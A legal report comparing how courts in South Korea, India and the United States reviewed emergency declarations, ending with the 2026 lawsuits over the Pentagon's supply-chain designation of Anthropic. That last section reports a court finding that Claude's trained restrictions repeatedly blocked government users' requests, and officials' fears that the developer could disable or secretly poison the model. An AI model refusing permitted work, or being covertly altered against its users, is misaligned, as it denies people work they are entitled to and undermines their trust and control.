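| December 4, 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
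| 12:48 a.m. | The speaker opens a session |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present, out of 300, vote to demand an end to martial law |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet approves the withdrawal |

The speaker had climbed a fence to get in. Aides piled furniture against doors while citizens outside obstructed the soldiers, and many soldiers were slow to use force. The opposition had enough members present to pass the motion alone, but 18 members of Yoon's party also voted for it. Yoon then took almost three and a half hours to comply.

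### The Constitutional Court removes the president

The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and the Constitutional Court had to decide whether to remove him. His lawyers argued that declaring martial law is a political act that courts cannot review, and that nothing remained to decide because he had lifted it within hours.

An older judgment gave the first argument some support. In 1997 the Supreme Court, South Korea's highest court for criminal appeals, upheld former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan's conviction for insurrection. It said that courts have no power to judge whether the conditions for martial law exist or whether declaring it was wise. But they could decide whether a declaration was a crime if its purpose was to subvert the constitution.

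On April 4, 2025, the eight justices of the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office and went further than the 1997 judgment. They held that they could review even a highly political decision for breaches of the constitution and the law, because impeachment exists to protect the constitutional order from officials who violate it. Lifting martial law did not prevent Yoon's removal, since the grounds for impeachment had arisen when he declared it.

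The justices asked whether a crisis existed that could objectively justify the president's judgment. This test leaves a president some room for error, but they found no such crisis. Yoon had complained about laws the opposition had passed, officials it had impeached and cuts it wanted in the 2025 budget. The justices noted that the disputed laws were not in force because he had vetoed them or held them back. The 2025 budget could not have disrupted the government in December 2024, when it was still spending under the 2024 budget. As for his suspicions of election fraud, the justices noted that the election commission had fixed most of its security weaknesses before the April 2024 vote. Yoon also said he had meant only to warn the public about the opposition, but the justices said the law does not allow martial law as a warning.

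The justices also found breaches of procedure. Yoon had given ministers no real chance to discuss the declaration, the prime minister and the responsible ministers had not countersigned it, and he had not formally notified the Assembly. Newsbeast's *Οριστική καθαίρεση του προέδρου Γιουν στη Νότια Κορέα από το Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο*, a Greek news report, quoted the court that day as finding that, apart from the declaration, he had used soldiers and police to stop the Assembly from exercising its powers. The justices credited the quick end of martial law to citizens' resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police, and did not count it in Yoon's favor.

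### The criminal trials

Prosecutors have also brought several cases against Yoon. The judgments in those cases matter less for the law on declaring emergencies than the one that removed him from office, but they have revealed more evidence about how he made his decision to declare martial law.

| Accusation | Latest judgment by late November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation, resisting arrest | Seven years in prison, Supreme Court, July 9, 2026 | Final |
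| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 19, 2026 | Appeal ruling due January 26, 2027 |
| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 30 years in prison, June 2026 | Yoon has appealed |
| Lying under oath about the cabinet meeting | Acquittal, Supreme Court, November 26, 2026 | Final |

Yoon's seven-year sentence puts criminal penalties behind a president's duty to consult the cabinet, which often has little practical importance. The appeals court found that he had violated the rights of nine ministers by failing to call them or notifying them too late. According to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026), the trial judges had given him five years, and the appeals court added two after convicting him on further charges. A judge can check whether a president met this duty without having to estimate any danger.

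The perjury acquittal does not undo this. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026), that case was about whether Yoon had already planned to hold a formal cabinet meeting when his prime minister advised one. Prosecutors said he had first called only six ministers.

In the insurrection trial, the judges put most weight on purpose, which fits the 1997 rule that a criminal court examines why a president declared martial law. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) reports that the presiding judge, Ji Gwi-yeon, inferred a plan to paralyze the Assembly from the wording of the military decree and from attempts to arrest politicians, including the leader of Yoon's own party. He held that sending armed soldiers to parliament was itself an act of insurrection. Yoon still argues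 that a declaration alone cannot be an insurrection, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

### India, 1976: no remedy while the emergency lasts

India's Supreme Court took the opposite course half a century earlier. On June 25, 1975, thirteen days after a court voided her election to parliament, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had the president declare an emergency because of "internal disturbance". The government suspended the right to sue to enforce several constitutional rights, including the right to life and liberty. It detained about 35,000 people, including opposition politicians, without trial under a security law. In August, Parliament amended the constitution to make the president's judgment that an emergency existed "final and conclusive", much as Canada's War Measures Act had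 done.

Nine state High Courts nonetheless held that detainees could argue that officials had not followed the security law itself or had acted in bad faith. The government appealed. In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, decided on April 28, 1976, the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that no detainee could challenge a detention on any of these grounds while the suspension lasted. At the hearing, Justice Hans Raj Khanna had asked whether there would be a remedy if a policeman killed someone out of personal enmity. The attorney general answered that there would be none while the emergency lasted.

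The majority did not decide whether India faced a genuine emergency. It accepted the declaration and held that the declaration and the suspension together closed the courts to people whom officials had detained without legal authority. Khanna dissented because he thought the state had no power to take a life or imprison anyone without the authority of law, even without the constitutional right. The next January the government passed him over for chief justice in favor of a more junior judge from the majority.

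Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977. A constitutional amendment in 1978 provided that no emergency could suspend the right to life and liberty. It also replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, and repealed the clause that made the president's satisfaction that one existed conclusive. The Supreme Court formally overruled *ADM Jabalpur* only on August 24, 2017, in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, a case about privacy. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had been in the 1976 majority, called the earlier judgments "seriously flawed".

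The overruling came forty-one years later, too late to help the detainees, and by then the amendment already protected later ones. Judges could legally have helped in 1976, since nine High Courts had found a way to do so without questioning the emergency. Their approach would have freed people detained illegally and left the government its other emergency powers.

### Can a court judge whether an emergency exists?

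The courts in Canada and South Korea did not need to predict danger themselves, so the usual objection that judges cannot do so had little force. The Canadian judges compared the cabinet's reasons with a statutory definition and with the advice ministers had received. The Korean justices mostly used public facts, such as which bills had become law, along with live television footage and the testimony of ministers and commanders.

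Evidence takes time to reach a court, however. The first Canadian challenge came on February 17, 2022, three days after the declaration and six days before its end. The government had already published its reasons, and a judge could have ruled that week that economic harm was not "serious violence". But the judge would not have known that CSIS disagreed with the cabinet or that nobody had written the promised threat assessment. The government released redacted cabinet minutes only after a challenger went to court for them, and much of the other evidence came from Rouleau's inquiry. Although the inquiry found the declaration justified, its material helped judges find it unlawful, a kind of help the US Supreme Court did not have in *Korematsu*.

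An early ruling against the Canadian declaration would also have carried a risk. If a judge had suspended the powers on February 18, police would have lost them while using them to clear Ottawa. The appeals court's view that ordinary law was enough might have proved right, but nobody could have been sure that day.

In Seoul, a court could have done almost nothing on the night of the declaration. Soldiers were inside the National Assembly about two hours after the president declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court had three vacancies. The law required seven justices to hear a case, and the remaining six could sit only because they had suspended that rule two months earlier. Even if someone had filed a challenge at once, a court order would have worked only if commanders obeyed it over the president's order to block the Assembly. The justices could have seen quickly that the decree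 banned the Assembly's work, which martial law does not permit, but the Assembly acted faster than any court could have. Its vote had legal force because the constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's members demand it.

Legislatures do not always provide that check. Canada's House of Commons approved a declaration that the courts later found unlawful, and India's Parliament tried to bar the courts from reviewing the emergency. A court's ruling on the declaration is most useful when the legislative majority supports the government, but in those cases the ruling is also likely to come after the government has used the powers.

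Neither court had to judge a secret forecast of mass death. Yoon cited threats from North Korea, as The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* reports, but the justices could reject his case by looking at political disputes that were public. If North Korea had answered the drone flights with an attack, South Korea would have faced a real military crisis, and a court that asked only whether the crisis existed would have had to find that it did. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to thousands of trash-carrying balloons from the North. Judges would need to know who ordered the flights and why to tell whether such an emergency was manufactured, and prosecutors could establish that only after Yoon had lost power.

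## Emergency statutes in the United States: from the steel seizure to the 2026 tariff ruling

The Canadian judges could compare the cabinet's reasons with Parliament's definition of an emergency. The main American statute on national emergencies does not define one, so US judges have mostly left the declaration alone and asked what it allows the president to do. They usually start from a case older than that statute. It arose in 1952, when President Truman seized the steel industry and claimed that his office gave him the power.

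### The steel mills, 1952

American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union was about to strike over pay. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett warned that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front. On April 8, hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day, and Congress took no action.

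Youngstown Sheet & Tube and other companies sued. A federal judge in Washington, David Pine, ruled for them on April 29. The Supreme Court took the case four days later, without waiting for the appeals court to decide it, and left the mills under government control until it ruled. On June 2, fifty-five days after the seizure, it ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize businesses in labor disputes. It had instead let them ask a court to delay a dangerous strike for up to eighty days, which Truman had chosen not to do.

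The majority did not need to find that Lovett was wrong about the danger to rule against the seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson noted in dissent that the companies had not contradicted the officials' sworn statements about it. The steelworkers walked out when the ruling came, and their strike lasted 53 days. Lovett complained that it had crippled arms production, but the front in Korea held. The danger was apparently real but bearable, though the justices could not have known that in June.

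Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which sorts a president's acts by what Congress has said about them. When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is greatest and a challenger will rarely win. When Congress has been silent, he and Congress may share the power, and the result depends on the circumstances. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies it to Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

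In his *Korematsu* dissent eight years earlier, Jackson had doubted that judges could assess a claim of military necessity. His categories let a judge rule on an emergency measure by reading statutes, without making that assessment. But they also give a president a great deal of authority whenever Congress writes an emergency statute loosely.

### What a declaration unlocks

In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been in a formal state of emergency since 1933, and that about 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that presidents drew from the old declarations and set rules for new ones.

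Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president proclaims an emergency, publishes the proclamation, and names the other statutes whose emergency powers he intends to use. The declaration gives him only the powers in those statutes. When President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in 2019, he invoked a law that lets the military carry out construction projects Congress has not authorized, and his administration took $3.6 billion from other military projects for a border wall. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice.

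Congress considered defining "national emergency" in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, but a Senate committee removed the definition because it feared that presidents would read it as a new grant of authority. A claimant challenging a declaration therefore has no general standard to rely on and must look for one in the particular statute the president invoked.

The drafters expected Congress to check the president's use of emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha, an immigration case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights that way, and in 1985 Congress substituted a resolution that the president can veto. Ending an emergency against his wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted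 twice to end President Trump's border emergency. He vetoed both resolutions, and both attempts to override him failed. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, when President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to end it a month later.

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law. To invoke it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit almost any transaction involving foreign-owned property. Presidents have mainly used IEEPA for sanctions, and for years they also used it to keep export controls in force after the export statute lapsed. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies continue. The first, which President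 Carter declared in 1979 when Iranian militants held American diplomats hostage, is still in effect although the hostages came home in January 1981.

### The tariff ruling

In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put a 25 percent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and imposed a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent for a time. Small businesses and twelve states sued. They won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their own rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Importers therefore paid the tariffs for about a year.

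In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. All six agreed on how to read the statute's text, but three did not join the rest of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion.

| Opinion | Justices | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the Court | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | A power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them |
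| Other parts of Roberts's opinion | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | So large a power needs clear authorization from Congress |
| Kagan's concurrence | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading of the statute is enough |
| Main dissent | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Tariffs are a normal way to regulate imports |

The government relied on two words, "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in a long list of powers. Roberts noted that the list never mentions tariffs or duties, while Congress used such terms in its tariff laws and usually capped the rate or duration. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The list also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

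The government answered that IEEPA lets the president ban a product, so it must also allow milder measures. This sounds sensible, since it is odd that a president may stop all imports from a country but not charge 5 percent on them. Roberts replied that tariffs differ in kind from the other powers IEEPA lists because they raise money. A president who can set tariffs at will has an income that Congress did not vote for, which a ban would not give him.

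Justice Brett Kavanaugh's argument had better historical support. In 1975 an appeals court upheld limited tariffs that President Nixon had imposed, interpreting the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. Congress repeated those words in IEEPA two years later, and Kavanaugh argued that people at the time would have understood them to cover tariffs. The majority thought that one cautious ruling from a specialized court did not settle what the words meant.

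### The major questions doctrine and emergencies

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress and which the Court had applied when it blocked the pandemic eviction ban and the vaccine-or-test rule. A possible reading of vague words is not enough, and judges are more skeptical if nobody has used the statute that way before. In 2023 the Court applied the doctrine to President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

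The tariffs had both features that raise this suspicion. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its nearly fifty years, and the government cited forecasts that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. The government argued that emergency statutes should be an exception because they exist to give presidents room to act. Roberts rejected this argument, quoting Jackson's remark in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

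Justice Elena Kagan thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result with "no major-questions thumb on the interpretive scales". Justice Gorsuch replied that Kagan and her colleagues had read equally broad language generously in the eviction, vaccine and student-loan cases. He argued that their sudden strictness looked like the doctrine under another name. His point about consistency is fair, but it also applies to justices who accept the doctrine. Kavanaugh, for example, had voted to block the eviction ban and the vaccine rule, yet he found that IEEPA authorized the tariffs clearly enough.

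The objection is more serious for a catastrophe than it was for tariffs. Legislators use broad words in emergency statutes partly because they cannot foresee the danger. A response to an unfamiliar disaster will probably be both unprecedented and very expensive, and courts applying the doctrine treat both facts as reasons to doubt that the response is lawful. Roberts's concern is also valid, because a government that wants to bypass Congress has an incentive to call its policy an emergency response. Congress could address both concerns by listing drastic measures in advance and limiting how long they last, as it has done in some tariff laws.

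### Were the emergencies real?

In the 2026 tariff ruling, the justices did not say whether courts can review a declaration of emergency. The government maintained that they cannot. Chief Justice Roberts, in a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, mentioned this claim only to show how much power the government's reading would give a president, who could set any tariff he liked just by declaring an emergency. He neither accepted nor rejected the claim. The majority said that its task was "to decide only" whether the power to regulate imports includes tariffs, and it left open what else that power covers.

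A president can therefore still declare an emergency over a trade deficit that has lasted for decades and use IEEPA to block goods. Courts have not decided whether such a deficit can be an "unusual" threat. The Court of International Trade examined the emergency more closely in May 2025, when it ruled that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" the drug threat, as IEEPA requires, and only gave Trump leverage over other governments. Under that test, a court accepts the president's account of the danger and decides whether the measure acts on it. The higher courts ruled for the challengers on other grounds.

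The six justices did not have to decide whether there was an emergency, because their answer would have been the same either way. In two other disputes that began in 2025, the statutes required a particular kind of event, and the claimants argued that no such event had happened.

### "Invasion" and the Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *W.M.M. v. Trump* explains that the act also applies when a "foreign nation or government" attempts, threatens or carries out an "invasion or predatory incursion" against US territory. Presidents had used the act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In 1948, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government remove a German under the act three years after the fighting ended, because judges had no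 authority to decide that a declared war was over.

On March 14, 2025, Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. The next day Judge James Boasberg in Washington ordered the government to stop removing people under the proclamation. Officials refused to turn around planes already in the air and flew more than a hundred men to a prison in El Salvador. On April 7 the Supreme Court set Boasberg's orders aside, five to four, holding that detainees had to bring habeas petitions in the districts where the government held them. But the Court required the government to give them notice in time to do so, and Kavanaugh wrote that all nine justices agreed that judicial review was available.

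Less than two weeks later, lawyers for Venezuelans detained in Texas told the Supreme Court that the government was about to remove their clients. At 12:52 a.m. on April 19, the justices ordered the government not to use the act to remove anyone in the group. In May they extended the order and asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to decide whether the act covered Tren de Aragua.

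On September 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit decided that the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 probably did not authorize the removal of alleged Tren de Aragua members. *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) reports that the majority deferred to Trump about what the gang had done but interpreted the statute itself, and found no war, invasion or predatory incursion. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented because he thought the president's declaration was conclusive, much as Justice Story had held in *Martin v. Mott*.

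The full court agreed to rehear the case at the government's request, which wiped out the panel's ruling. On August 13, 2026, all seventeen judges agreed to dismiss the appeal as moot. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) explained that the government had by then used ordinary immigration law to remove the three men who had sued. No order about the 1798 act could help them, and no judge had certified a class of the other detainees whose claims would survive. The Supreme Court had expressly allowed removals under other laws.

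Vladeck argues that the government ended the case because it expected to lose. He writes that, by every public indication, nobody has left the country under the act since the flights of March 2025, so the challengers got much of what they wanted. But the government also avoided a binding ruling on what counts as an invasion. *W.M.M. v. Trump* ended without that ruling even though it had reached the full court with thorough briefs and the Supreme Court had directly asked for an answer.

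Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have ruled for the government anyway. He wrote that judges must defer when a president declares an invasion. In Ho's view, deferring to Trump's broader January 2025 declaration about illegal immigration made it even easier to defer on one gang.

### "Rebellion" and the National Guard

Each state has a National Guard, a part-time military force that the governor normally commands. A federal statute lets the president take control of Guard troops when there is a foreign invasion or a rebellion against the federal government, when there is a danger of either, or when he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces". In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles turned violent in places, Trump took control of 4,000 California troops over the governor's objection.

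Judge Charles Breyer ordered the government to return the troops, but three judges of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, suspended his order. They rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's decision, but set a standard that was easy for him to meet. His decision had to reflect a "colorable assessment" (one that is at least plausible) of the facts and law within "a range of honest judgment", a standard the Ninth Circuit restated in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025). By that standard, the panel thought Trump could probably claim he was unable to enforce the law.

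In October, a different Ninth Circuit panel used the same standard to let Trump take control of the Guard in Portland, Oregon. Judge Ryan Nelson, a panel member, thought courts could not review such orders at all, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit upholds stay of TRO blocking Trump's federalization of California Guard*. Judge Susan Graber, dissenting, accused the majority of relying on "fabrication or propaganda". The Justice Department later admitted that some of the data behind the decision was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). In a Chicago case, another appeals court applied the deferential standard but found too little evidence to justify sending troops.

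The Chicago dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Illinois*. On December 23, 2025, the Court kept the troops out, mainly because of how it interpreted the phrase "regular forces." The government argued that the phrase meant federal law-enforcement officers, but the Court held that it probably means the regular military. Under that reading, the president would have to show that even the military could not enforce the law. Since federal law generally forbids the military to enforce domestic law, he would also have to identify a law that allowed it to do so. The ruling was preliminary, but within days the Trump administration gave up control of the California troops.

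The government then asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss its appeals. Chief Judge Murguia (2026) granted the request in the Portland case in February. In the Los Angeles case, the state argued that a court should refuse such a request when the losing side is trying to avoid a ruling (*Plaintiffs-Appellees' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The government replied that the objection made no sense, since the Supreme Court had already found the government's argument unlikely to succeed (*Defendants-Appellants' Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). That reply covered only one of the three situations, because the Court had not settled in *Illinois* what counts as a rebellion.

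The Los Angeles panel refused the request and ruled on October 23, 2026, by two votes to one. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the judges had already heard the arguments and begun preparing a decision, and that the majority did not want the government to avoid a binding ruling while keeping the same claims for later. Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the panel should have allowed the appeal to be dropped.

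Judge Jennifer Sung wrote the opinion, and Judge Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, joined it. She defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole. The majority accepted that protesters in Los Angeles had attacked officers and damaged property, but found nothing close to a rebellion. It could reach this result under the deferential standard of 2025 because it held that the claim of rebellion fell outside the range of honest judgment.

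The Ninth Circuit ruled sixteen months after the National Guard deployment began and almost ten months after it ended. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, concedes that the ruling has little immediate effect but thinks it matters for the next president who wants to use troops at home. It binds only courts in the western states. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits also differed in what their orders could achieve. The Venezuelans in the Fifth Circuit case had already left the country, so an order could not help them, while California's governor could still lose command of the Guard again.

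### How far to trust the president about the trigger

Ho and Nelson both want judges to accept the president's word that the condition for using the power exists. Presidents receive intelligence that judges never see, and voters hold them responsible if an attack or uprising succeeds. These statutes also cover the "danger" of a rebellion and a "threatened" invasion, so Congress evidently meant presidents to act on forecasts. If a president had to prove a rebellion in court before sending troops, a city might fall before the court ruled.

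The Cato Institute's *Not Everything Is an Emergency* takes the opposite view and argues that courts should fully review every trigger. If a president's declaration is conclusive, the conditions in the statute limit only presidents who choose to obey them. Somin would give the president little deference, and thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong to let the Los Angeles deployment go ahead in 2025. Full review need not stop a president from acting first, because a court can rule days later, as Judge Breyer did in the Los Angeles case.

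The events of 2025 give more support to those who want judges to check the government's facts. Vladeck notes that the administration's own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis of the Tren de Aragua proclamation. In Portland, troops stayed under Trump's control partly because judges believed figures that the government later withdrew. In both cases, as in *Korematsu*, the government's better access to information did not make its account more reliable.

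When judges ruled against the government in 2025 and 2026, they mostly did so by interpreting the statutes, without disputing the government's factual claims. That approach would not settle a case in which armed men had attacked an American city and the president said, based on secret intelligence, that a foreign government had sent them. The ruling would depend on whether that was true, which the judge could not check without seeing the intelligence, and the government would have the most reason to withhold it in such a case.

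## Orders against an AI developer in 2026: the supply-chain designation and the model shutdown

In 2026 two US government departments acted against Anthropic, a San Francisco company, because of what its artificial intelligence might do. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and, if given the tools, carry out tasks on their own. In March the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, excluded Claude from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its most advanced models.

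The government did not declare a catastrophe in either case, and the statutes it used, or probably used, do not require a declared emergency. The harm officials feared had not happened. The tariff ruling depended on the meaning of a few words in a statute, but the judges in the Anthropic cases had to both interpret statutory language and decide how far to trust a forecast about a new technology.

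### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were in place when the Department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

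That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier should hold a veto over the military. The Department could use another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

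On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept his terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even for purposes unrelated to the military.

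Officials completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated the following Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes at once. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the global trade in computer parts had exposed military systems to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously give it an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information-technology product,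 maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to interfere with how it works.

Under both statutes, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 act also requires him to notify the supplier and let it respond. He may postpone both steps until after the exclusion if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, and Hegseth made that finding.

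The statutes also differ on judicial review. A supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act only in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and only within 60 days. The court works from the agency's record, and the government may show it classified evidence that the supplier never sees. Section 3252 bars review only when the secretary uses his power to keep information about a decision secret. The government filed its whole record publicly, so that bar did not stop the case.

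Anthropic therefore sued twice on March 9, in San Francisco over section 3252 and the orders of February 27, and in Washington over the 2018 act. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, but left the Department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case proceeded, but put the case on a fast schedule. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against telling the Department how to obtain vital AI "during an active military conflict".

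### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

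Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He asserted that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Department had used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

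Lin then examined Michael's forecast that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, made a similar prediction at a hearing. He said the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software".

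Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot do this. It supplies a finished model that does not change by itself. Once the Department has installed the model, the company cannot see how the Department uses it, alter it or switch it off. Any new version must pass the Department's tests before installation. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael repeated his warning about interference during operations, but he left it out of his next declaration a week later. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Department could test future versions and decide whether to install them. She noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left the Department's distrust of Anthropic as the only reason specific to the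 company.

Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish criticism. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a claimant must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years without any official calling the company a risk.

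She also found that the officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defense, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for cybersecurity.

Lin also found a due process violation, because the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first letting the company respond. A hearing might have changed the result, since Michael's memo was based on a mistake about the technology that Anthropic could have corrected.

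The judge set aside Hegseth's measures and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. The government had not shown that the earlier injunction, in force for five months, had caused any harm. The Department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The judge rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action.

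### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

Four weeks later, on September 25, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

An important question was whether "manipulate" implies a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it must, because the word appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed, holding that people can manipulate things without bad intent and that the act is concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to follow a set of written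 principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks.

Katsas then accepted the Department's forecast. The trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform as intended. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Department could reasonably worry that a defense system would "fail to engage". The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter an installed model. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert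 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

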